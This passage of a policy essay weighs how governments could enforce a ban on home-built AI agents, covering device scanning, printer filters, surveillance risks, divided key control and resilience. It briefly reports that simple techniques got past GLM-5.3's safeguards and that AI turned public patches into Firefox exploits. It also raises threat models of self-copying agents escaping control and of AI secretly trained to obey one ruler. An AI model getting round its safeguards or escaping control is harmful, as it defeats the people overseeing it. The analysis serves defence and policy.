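The distinction between known and new images would also apply to agents. To find a known image, software compares its digital fingerprint with a database, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organization, considers this effective and compatible with privacy. A computer could check its files for the fingerprints of forbidden models in the same way. To find a new image, software has to judge what the image shows, which leads to more mistakes. Software would usually have to make a similar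 judgment to find an altered model or a newly written agent program.

In 2021, Apple designed a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that iPhone users uploaded. It would have alerted Apple only after about 30 matches, a threshold that Apple expected to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022 after strong criticism. Requiring many matches would not work for detecting people who build agents, because a builder may need to download only one model.

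The EU's members have spent more than four years negotiating how far companies may search private messages for evidence of child abuse, even though almost everyone condemns such abuse and the members share a parliament and a court. A law to search people's computers for useful software would be harder to agree on.

### Printers that block guns

Recent laws on printed firearms are the closest parallel to a ban on home-built agents, because they regulate the machine in the owner's home. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and that some cost only a few hundred dollars. American authorities received reports of about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, though nobody knows how many of these were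 printed.

In May 2026, New York became the first state to pass a law requiring 3D printers to block gun parts. Software would compare every design with a library of firearm components and reject designs that are too similar. A panel of experts has to set the standard first. The requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest, and later if the panel decides the technology isn't ready.

California's version became law on September 26, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). Legislators changed it at the last moment so that the main duty takes effect only after ASTM, a private standards organization, issues a technical standard. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (2026), the trade writer Kerry Stevenson predicts that ASTM will never issue one, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless parts. If the software accepts a hand drill, he argues, designers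 will make guns that look like drills. A company that sells shape-recognition software told the Associated Press that the technology is mature and ready for this use. Neither side has yet had to prove its claim on home printers.

Even a working filter would not cover every machine. California exempts existing printers, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*. A similar exemption for computers would leave out every machine now in use, many of which will be able to run better models than they can today. Owners can also modify their machines. The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) analyzed in June therefore banned people from knowingly selling or giving away modified printers. A government that required monitoring software on computers would need a similar rule against removing it, and a way to find out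 who had removed it.

Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports both laws but told the Associated Press that they are "not going to work". Criminals, he argues, can alter their designs or print elsewhere. He also expects stricter filters to block more innocent items. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) that New York is forcing surveillance and censorship on every artist, engineer and hobbyist who owns a printer.

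Agents are harder to block than 3D-printed guns. A printer filter can look for the rough shape of a gun barrel, but no comparable physical constraint limits how someone writes a program. A filter for agents would also have to stop more than careless or impulsive people. Officials can tolerate a weaker filter for guns if each one that gets through can kill a few people, but not for agents that can devastate a country.

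### Inspecting other countries' policing

An agent built in one country can act in any other over the internet, so a government that monitors its own residents perfectly is still exposed to agents built elsewhere. In the earlier example with five attempted catastrophes a year, the world's police could miss only one attempt in 500. If builders are spread evenly among the world's people, about one attempt in 500 would come from a country of about 17 million, slightly smaller than the Netherlands. If that country monitored no one, police everywhere else would have to catch every attempt. Builders could also move there, or rent a computer there from abroad.

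A state might refuse to take the necessary precautions, perhaps because it values freedom or privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Governments disagree too much about privacy to adopt equally strict monitoring by themselves. Indian law can require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, though only for serious crimes and without revealing its content. Chinese law requires internet companies to give the authorities technical access and help with decryption, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. The EU is about to exempt encrypted messages from monitoring. A worldwide ban would need all these governments to meet the same standard of detection, and each would want proof that the others had met it.

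International bodies already do some of this for money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force sends experts from other countries to judge whether a government's police, regulators and courts actually stop criminals from moving money, and it publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. But the evaluations are years apart, and the experts judge whether a system works reasonably well, not whether it misses fewer than one case in 500.

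To measure what share of violations the local police catch, inspectors would have to stage violations and count how many the police caught. Even if the police caught every one, it would take about 1,500 staged attempts to show with 95 percent confidence that they stop at least 99.8 percent of violations. Repeating this in 193 countries would take about 290,000 attempts. The inspectors would have to keep the police from knowing which attempts were tests, and hide them as well as real builders would.

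Inspectors would also need access to the monitoring system to check that it covered everyone. In a country with something like the Panopticon, that could let foreigners see recordings of the whole population, including ministers, soldiers and weapons designers. Governments would want to exempt such people, who are also the best placed to build a forbidden agent for the state.

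## The risk that preventive surveillance becomes a tool of totalitarian rule

Software that can find an illegal AI agent on a home computer can also find a leaflet criticizing the government. A state that monitors everyone to enforce the ban therefore gains much of what it would need for totalitarian rule, in which a government tries to control all of public and private life and allows no organized opposition. The officials who build the system may not intend this, but they can't choose who will control it in twenty years.

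### The phrase "turnkey totalitarianism"

In April 2012, *Wired* published an article by James Bamford about a $2 billion data center that the National Security Agency (NSA) was building in Utah. One of his sources was William Binney, a former NSA official who had largely automated the agency's worldwide eavesdropping. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". A turnkey product is ready for immediate use. The NSA's director told Congress that the agency did not have the equipment to collect Americans' email inside the United States. EFF found this hard to believe because it had evidence of an NSA monitoring center in an AT&T building in San Francisco.

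Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in June 2013, spoke of "turn-key tyranny". He argued that only policy restrained the agencies, and that policies change. Popik's *Turnkey Tyranny* quotes his prediction that a new leader would one day "flip the switch" because of some new threat, and that people would be unable to oppose it.

A week later, Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) praised a blog post by Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Sanchez imagined that a law put cameras in every home, and that for many years the police switched them on only with a warrant and used them properly. He objected that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if malicious, panicked or overconfident people took control of it.

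Bostrom quotes this passage in his 2019 paper and then writes that "developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk", even if nobody intends to use the system for totalitarian rule. Without crediting anyone for the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism", he applies what the whistleblowers had used as an accusation against an overreaching agency to a system that humanity might have good reason to build.

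### Bostrom's timing argument

Bostrom thinks a dangerous discovery might leave governments only days or hours to respond, while a system for monitoring everyone takes years to build. Winning political support would take more time. A system meant to stop the first attacks must therefore exist before the discovery, with most of it switched off. But whoever controls it could later switch it on for another purpose.

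The estimate of days or hours is too pessimistic for AI agents. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by a few months, so governments would probably get more than a few days' warning. But the argument still holds with a few months' warning, because building the surveillance system would take many years.

Even on standby, the system would have to monitor part of the population, because engineers can't know how many false alarms a detector raises until they have tried it on many real people. They would have to keep testing it as computers and AI models changed.

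Bostrom replies to the worry about tyranny that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. Let *c* be the chance that a crisis would lead a government to build such a system anyway. Let *k* be the chance that a calm project ends in totalitarian rule, and *w* the same chance for a crisis project. If the calm project completely replaces the crisis project, it reduces the risk when

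k < c · w

If *k* is 5 percent and *w* is 20 percent, building early reduces the risk only if *c* is more than 25 percent. The reply is plausible for a country that expects a serious attack, but much weaker for one that might never need the system.

A crisis can also come after the calm project is finished, and a frightened government could then remove its safeguards, so the value of *k* has to include that possibility. Bostrom mentions that somebody could subvert a well-meant project, that its faults might appear only after it had run normally for a while, and that other governments might copy it without the safeguards. He adds that the system might be worth building even if it somewhat increased the risk of totalitarianism.

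### What Bostrom endorses

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends worldwide surveillance. Critics point out that he published the paper in a policy journal and began it with a list of policy implications. In that list, he writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to be generally able to deal with inventions that put mass destruction within everyone's reach. His defenders reply that he is analyzing what would follow if such inventions exist, not proposing surveillance.

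Bostrom claims that general protection against dangerous inventions requires extremely effective policing, made possible by surveillance. He calls this a considerable reason to develop such policing, whose strength depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. But he does not say whether the reasons in favor outweigh the reasons against. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he thinks they are already well known, and he warns readers not to take his silence to mean that they are weak. In practice, he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

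Some passages are less cautious than his defenders suggest. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one superpower could in theory become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else, which would suffice even if the means were not fully legitimate. He is describing what the argument requires here, not what he would like to happen.

Bostrom's argument also gives limited support to a ban on agents, because it favors only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Nearly everyone condemns blowing up a city, but many people would like an agent to run their shop. His argument wouldn't cover using the system to stop shopkeepers from running agents, unless the government could show that those agents were likely to cause a catastrophe.

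### Whether governments are the greater danger

Governments have killed far more people than lone attackers have. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting soldiers who died in battle. Many historians consider his figure too high, but by any serious estimate the Holocaust, Stalin's rule and Mao's famine together killed tens of millions. The Global Terrorism Database records very roughly half a million deaths from terrorism since 1970, mostly in attacks by organized groups. The deadliest attacks by one or two people have each killed a few hundred.

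This history is a poor guide to a world in which one person could kill millions, because no individual has had that power. But it is good evidence of how some governments treat people who can't resist them. The surveillance system only gives a government the ability to stop catastrophes, and the government must also want to stop them.

In a footnote, Bostrom considers the extreme case of a ruler who kills a large part of the population. Today this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. He thinks the ruler would often have less reason to kill, too, because the police force would already keep the ruler in power and automation would make it cheap to give everyone a good life. This argument offers some reassurance about mass murder but none about the loss of freedom.

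### Stable totalitarianism

The damage a totalitarian government does also depends on how long it lasts. In a 2008 essay, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why such governments had been fairly short-lived. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, successors relaxed the system after Stalin and Mao died. People under totalitarian rule could also see that life was better elsewhere, which undermined officials' faith in the system.

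Caplan thought technology could remove these weaknesses. Medicine might keep a dictator alive much longer, and better tests of personality or loyalty might keep reformers out of the leadership. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbors. He guessed a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 percent if only one country remained. These are personal guesses, but they show that he worried more about political centralization than about any particular invention.

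Surveillance alone has not been enough to save a regime. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and over 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the government still fell, partly because Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and local commanders were unwilling to fire on huge crowds.

AI could make such refusals less important. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do their work could let a very small group take power without them. They also warned that someone could secretly train military or government AI to obey one person.

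In 2022, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how long an institution could last once it controlled AGI. It could store an exact digital copy of its goals, correct any copying errors, and have many AI systems check one another for changes. Since these systems need not age or die, the institution would not face the problem of succession. They concluded that a dominant institution could preserve its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though this assumes that its engineers know how to make AI follow those goals reliably.

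A ban on general agents would make this kind of lock-in harder if the government obeyed it too. But AI that reads everyone's files, judges their intentions and sends out the police is close to a general agent. A government would be tempted to exempt itself to enforce the ban, and would then control the only legal agents in the country.

### Whether repression creates more attackers

Surveillance might also increase the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that Bostrom says too little about what makes someone part of the apocalyptic residual. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism also radicalizes a significant part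 of the real residual, and that expanded policing could do the same even if the government means well.

Suppose monitoring increases the share of attempted catastrophes that police stop from 99 to 99.8 percent. Successful attacks would then fall by four fifths, from one in 100 attempts to one in 500. But if resentment of the monitoring made attempts five times as common, as many attacks would succeed as before.

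A fivefold rise seems large, and a novel can't show whether it is likely. The economist Alan Krueger found that international terrorists come disproportionately from countries with few civil liberties, which fits the idea. But most of them had political aims and did not want to end civilization. Aum Shinrikyo, one of the clearest real examples of an apocalyptic group, formed in democratic Japan. In Liu's novel, too, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire whom environmentalism radicalized.

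### Comparing the two risks

Let *D* be the chance of a catastrophic attack without the system, and *e* the share of that danger the system would remove. Let *Q* be the increase in the chance of totalitarian rule that the system causes. Each disaster costs a share *L* of the world's normal well-being every year for *T* years. The system does more good than harm if

e · D · L(attack) · T(attack) > Q · L(tyranny) · T(tyranny)

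In the table below, the chance of an attack is 10 percent, and the system reduces that chance by 80 percent. Devastation reduces the world's well-being by 30 percent for a century, and totalitarian rule reduces it by 50 percent for as long as the regime lasts. Extinction eliminates all well-being for the million years humanity might otherwise have survived.

| Disaster the system might prevent | How long totalitarian rule would last | Largest acceptable increase in the chance of totalitarian rule |
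|---|---|---|
| Devastation | 60 years | 8 percentage points |
| Devastation | 600 years | 0.8 points |
| Devastation | 6,000 years | 0.08 points |
| Extinction | 6,000 years | Any increase |
| Extinction | 1 million years | 16 points |

How much extra risk of tyranny is acceptable to prevent an attack depends mostly on how permanent the tyranny and the attack's damage would be. Estimates of how long tyranny would last differ by factors of thousands, while making the surveillance system twice as effective only doubles the acceptable increase in risk. Even a small chance of permanent tyranny is a strong reason not to build the system if the attack would leave survivors who could rebuild. The system looks much better if the attack would kill everyone, at least to people who give the distant future a lot of weight.

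If the monitoring system required a single world government, Caplan's guesses imply that the chance of a thousand-year tyranny would rise from 0.1 to 25 percent. The expected loss from tyranny would then be about fifty times the system's expected benefit in the devastation case, but in the extinction case the benefit would be hundreds of times the loss. However, Caplan was not estimating the effect of a monitoring system, and governments might run one together without merging into a single state.

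For agents, the chance of an attack is also very uncertain. The hacking tests of 2026 revealed dangerous abilities, but not the ability to devastate civilization. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent instead of 10, the acceptable increases in the table would be a tenth as large, except in the fourth row, where the system would still be worth any increase.

The formula leaves out harm that everyone would suffer even if no tyrant took over. Bostrom expects that people who think everything they do is being recorded may become more guarded and conventional. The legal researcher Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics dropped suddenly after Snowden's revelations, although reading them was legal.

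### How surveillance powers have grown and shrunk

Governments have often used surveillance for purposes they did not mention when they introduced it, and have sometimes cut it back afterwards.

| System | Original purpose | Later use | Later limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British surveillance law of 2000 | Investigating crime and terrorism | In 2008, a town council followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area | Since 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval |
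| NSA database of foreigners' messages | Foreign intelligence | The FBI searched it for information on protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign | Stricter rules cut FBI searches about Americans from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023 |
| Singapore's Covid tracing app | Finding people exposed to the virus | Police used its data in a murder investigation | A 2021 law restricted police use to serious crimes |

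The Justice Department's inspector general found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to demand phone records, as Sanchez noted in his Cato Institute post. Agents had improperly obtained journalists' records and used national security powers in unrelated cases, and their superiors later tried to hide this. American law also permits some uses that surprise the public, such as keeping evidence of ordinary crimes that officials come across during foreign intelligence surveillance.

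Congress ended a Pentagon program called Total Information Awareness in 2003 after a public outcry over privacy. Bamford considers the NSA's later work a partial realization of the same plan, according to Democracy Now!. This suggests that canceling a program may not stop an agency from pursuing its aims elsewhere. But some programs do end. *Statement of Julian Sanchez* (2013), his Senate testimony, mentions a defunct program that collected internet records in bulk. In 2015, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records after an official review board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

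None of these countries became totalitarian because of these powers, so the cases don't show that expanding them inevitably leads to tyranny. But journalists, leakers, judges and inspectors had to expose the misuse before anyone corrected it, and a would-be dictator would try to silence those people first. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because they don't include abuses that stayed hidden.

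China's Xinjiang region shows what preventive monitoring can do without such checks. In 2019, Human Rights Watch analyzed an app that police there used to collect data for a central system. The system flagged people for reasons such as using too much electricity or having certain messaging programs on their phones, and police sent some of them to detention camps. The official purpose was to prevent terrorism. The system combined the same kinds of weak signals that a search for home-built agents would use, but China was already authoritarian, so this is not an example of a free country becoming totalitarian through surveillance.

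### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) tested whether a supplier can limit how a government uses AI for surveillance. Anthropic allowed its Claude models to do most national security work but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

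The company refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected that the law allows too much surveillance. Agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI can combine these into a complete picture of anyone's life. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and did not accuse the Department of using Claude to spy on Americans.

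The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (ClickOrlando, 2026). He and Amodei may have meant different things by "mass surveillance." If the term covers only what the law forbids, analyzing purchased records doesn't count, however many people it affects. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon has a similar gap. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reports that the contract restricts the "unconstrained" collection of private information but not of public information.

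In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

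The case shows that a company can refuse to help and that courts can limit how the government retaliates. But a refusal stops surveillance only if the government has no other supplier, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government punishing Anthropic.

### A monitoring system with divided control

Legal rules and equipment design can both restrain a surveillance system. In Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014), Sanchez rejects the view that a government may build any system it likes as long as the rules for using it are good enough. Binney said, for example, that the NSA could have limited its collection to international messages by placing its equipment where undersea cables come ashore. It instead chose switching stations inside the country, which also carry domestic messages.

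Bostrom's proposal for reducing the risk is structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to approve each use of the system, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate decision. Applied to home-built agents, such a system could work like this:

1. Software on each computer looks for signs of an illegal agent and keeps an encrypted record of recent activity. The only thing it sends out is an alarm.
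2. Seven institutions, such as a court, a privacy regulator and an inspector whom the opposition appoints, each hold one piece of the decryption key. Any five pieces are enough to use it.
3. After an alarm, an investigator asks to see one hour of that computer's record and gives a reason.
4. The institutions review the request without learning the owner's name. If five agree, they jointly decrypt that hour and nothing else.
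5. A public log stores a cryptographic fingerprint of every request, so that nobody can change or delete one unnoticed.
6. The computer erases unopened records after 30 days.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key into pieces in 1979. In the simplest case, which requires two pieces, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder has a different point elsewhere on the line. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one point isn't enough to narrow it down at all, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. If five pieces are needed, the holders use points on a curve that takes five points to determine.

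In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues proposed a way to check secret surveillance orders. Judges would publish a cryptographic commitment to each order, which fixes the order's contents without revealing them. Companies and agencies could then prove that they had followed the orders, and the public could learn how many there were. These proofs cover only what passes through the system, so they would not reveal a second, secret copy of the data.

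Divided control protects people well if the institutions sharing it are independent. Suppose each of the seven institutions has a 10 percent chance of giving in to improper pressure. If they are independent, the chance that at least five give in is about 1 in 5,700. But if one ruler has a 10 percent chance of gaining control of all seven together, the chance that at least five fail is about 10 percent, more than 500 times as high.

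Requiring extra approvals also makes the system less reliable at its original task. If each institution is unavailable 10 percent of the time, the investigator will fail to get five approvals for about 2.6 percent of alarms. But in the earlier example with five undeterrable builders, police could miss no more than 0.2 percent of attempts. The institutions could avoid delays by approving requests automatically, but then they would no longer be checking the requests.

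Bostrom also suggests having ordinary citizens review recordings. The system would send an anonymous recording to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would see it only if at least 10 of them found it suspicious. A government would find it harder to pressure a new group of strangers each time. But if each person wrongly suspects an innocent recording 10 percent of the time, about 55 percent of innocent recordings would go to the authorities. The system would also need many reviews. 5,000 false alarms a day would require 500,000 reviews, so in a population of 5 million, each person would have to review a recording about once every ten days.

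Citizens would also need to know that the software does only what the government claims. Experts could check this if the government published the code, but publishing it would help builders of illegal agents avoid detection.

### Expiry dates and courts

A sunset clause makes a power expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so supporters have to defend it again after the emergency has passed. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made 14 of them permanent, but the provision on business records, which the NSA had used to collect phone records, remained temporary and lapsed in 2020.

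Courts can block individual surveillance requests or strike down a whole program. In 2014, the European Union's highest court annulled a law that had required telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications. Secret courts have a harder task because they usually hear only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012, the US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance granted more than 33,900 requests and rejected 11. The rejection count understates the court's scrutiny, because its judges often demand changes before they approve a request. In one three-month period in 2013, they had about a quarter of requests substantially changed.

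Even a conscientious judge can only enforce the definitions in the law. Under one Defense Department regulation that EFF describes, a message counts as "collected" only once the government has processed it into an intelligible form or an official has received it for use. An agency could therefore store everyone's messages for years and truthfully say it had not collected them.

### When one government controls every key-holder

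Neither cryptography nor courts can protect the system from a government that controls all seven institutions. The encryption keeps out anyone with fewer than five pieces of the key, but such a government has all seven. Gaining that control may not take long. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities suspended about 2,700 judges within a day.

A government could place some of the pieces abroad to guard against its own successors. If three of the seven holders were in other democracies and refused to cooperate, a dictator could not open existing records. But the dictator could order the software's makers to send out an update that copied all newly collected data to a new server, which could be read without the foreign holders' cooperation.

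Engineers could make this harder by building chips that accept updates only with the foreign holders' approval. The government would then have to replace or break into millions of computers, which would be slow and hard to hide. But a country would give foreigners a veto over its own police, and it might lose its defenses against illegal agents during a diplomatic quarrel. Few governments would accept that, and the most powerful ones, whose misuse of the system would do the most harm, would have the least reason to agree.

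The safeguards would still be useful against a corrupt official or a minister who wanted to spy on a rival. They could also slow down a government trying to take control, and force it to break the rules openly while courts, newspapers and elections still existed. How much that delay would help depends on whether soldiers, officials and voters use it to resist. Deleting old records also helps, because a ruler who takes over the whole system could watch people from then on but couldn't search what they said years earlier.

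## Ways to limit harm without monitoring everyone

If a government never builds a system for monitoring everyone, a future dictator can't inherit one. But the government can do without such a system only if an undetected agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the formula for the required interception rate, r ≥ 1 − ε/(Npq), monitoring raises *r*, the share of violations that the authorities stop. Other measures reduce the *r* they need. These measures can slow growth in the number of builders, *N*, lower *q*, the share of successful violations that are catastrophic, or help society recover from attacks, which raises ε, the number of attacks it can tolerate each year.

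### Using the months before a capability spreads

Toner assumes that dangerous capabilities will become cheap, and wants governments to prepare before they do. During the adaptation buffer, only a few companies have a capability, but everyone can see what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with it. A government could help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security, and get the newest AI into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. It could also pay for vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and improve the detection of outbreaks. Toner offers these measures as illustrations, because she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity. None of the measures requires the government to know what people run on their own computers.

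She describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a while, which delays the spread. Researchers can also predict dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparations start sooner. AI companies already run trials to measure how much their models would help people make biological weapons. Governments can also add restrictions. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

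Anthropic created a buffer of this kind in April 2026. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at building complete cyberattacks for a general release, so it gave the model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The paper was published for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also demonstrated GLM-5.3's abilities in its attacks on Firefox.

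Finding a flaw protects nobody until the developer repairs it and users install the repair. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users the patch gap. In their Firefox experiment, loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer. The AI model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack, according to the Russian report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, would have had to deliver every repair within 12 hours to be sure of staying ahead of the attacks. The researchers advise developers to shorten the gap, and to avoid repairing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

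Large institutions move much more slowly than browser makers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, which is close to Barry's estimate. If a hospital needs two years to replace its old systems, it remains exposed for about a year and a half after attackers get a new capability. Keeping models private for another year would cut that period to about half a year.

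Toner admits that the buffer might be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or power companies could find their systems too hard to fix. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

She leaves out agents that escape control because humanity has experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than itself. Repaired software would obstruct both criminals and agents acting on their own. But defenders can prepare in time only if they know roughly what the attacker will be able to do, and they can't know that about an agent that plans better than they do.

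### Resilience instead of a single barrier

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that trying to keep people from getting dangerous AI is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. A single discovery that made models cheap to train could defeat the policy, and the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and want to spread that capacity across many institutions.

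If an attack has to get past four independent defenses that each stop 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If one defense fails completely, one in 1,000 succeeds, which may still be bearable. But if the only defense is keeping the model secret, no defense remains once somebody publishes it. Real defenses are not fully independent, though, and an AI model that is better at hacking might weaken all four at once.

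Computer security developed this way. Early internet worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could shut down leading shopping sites and search engines. In response, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically, built safer browsers and delivered fixes faster, while governments did not restrict access to computers.

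Kapoor and Narayanan also note that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download these tools, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can test them more thoroughly. The comparison is less reassuring for agents, because a skilled person has to turn the flaw a fuzzer finds into an attack, whereas GLM-5.3 both found the flaw and built the attack.

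Some defenses are working. Epoch AI's researchers failed to make GLM-5.3 break into Google's Chrome browser in the same way, despite spending about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of each Firefox attack. Better engineering seems to have made attacks far more expensive without anyone having to identify the attackers, though a stronger model might still succeed against Chrome.

The wider evidence from autumn 2026 is harder to interpret. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, but says he is nervous about it. After he made the claim, so many companies disclosed critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.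 Lambert expects an expensive period in which the software industry learns to work differently, and he takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. That strain could equally mean that responders have little capacity left for a larger wave of attacks.

The strongest practical objection, which Kapoor and Narayanan raise themselves, is that governments have invested too little in resilience. This is partly because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies remain poorly defended. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents adaptation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities rather than a replacement for them.

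Resilience works against both misuse and agents acting on their own, because neither can exploit a repaired flaw. Recovery may fail against an agent acting on its own, however. People can restore a hospital's computers once an attack is over, but an agent that keeps copying itself and changing its methods might never stop attacking.

### Controlling DNA, chemicals and chips

Someone with a capable agent may still need things that an agent cannot produce. Sytsma expects some of these to remain scarce after the models are cheap, and the best example is synthetic DNA. Building a virus from its genetic code generally starts with ordering DNA from a company, which can compare the order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening affects only laboratories that buy synthetic DNA.

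Many companies that sell synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, but not very reliably. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the material. Two years later, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

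That is a large improvement, but people could avoid the suppliers by making DNA themselves with machines that fit on a laboratory bench. Manufacturers could build the screening into these machines, though they would have to keep it up to date and stop owners from removing it.

Governments also control ingredients for explosives. Since 2021, sellers in the European Union have had to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals within 24 hours. Buyers with a plausible cover story are harder to catch. In 2011 a Norwegian terrorist registered a farming business and bought six tonnes of fertilizer for a bomb. An AI agent could make such a cover story easier to build by creating a company website, a purchase history and convincing correspondence.

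Screening of this kind works against a person and against an agent acting on its own, because both have to order from the same suppliers. The agent would also need somebody to receive and use the goods, and that person might notice something wrong. But screening does not prevent attacks on computer networks, which do not require chemicals or DNA.

Advanced chip factories are even easier to supervise than DNA suppliers because there are so few of them. Toner thinks export controls can limit how many projects are able to train frontier models, but can't stop somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement. The controls also don't affect the millions of graphics cards that people already own. They can slow the arrival of new dangerous capabilities, but they don't prevent people from using existing ones at home.

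### Machines that refuse to copy money

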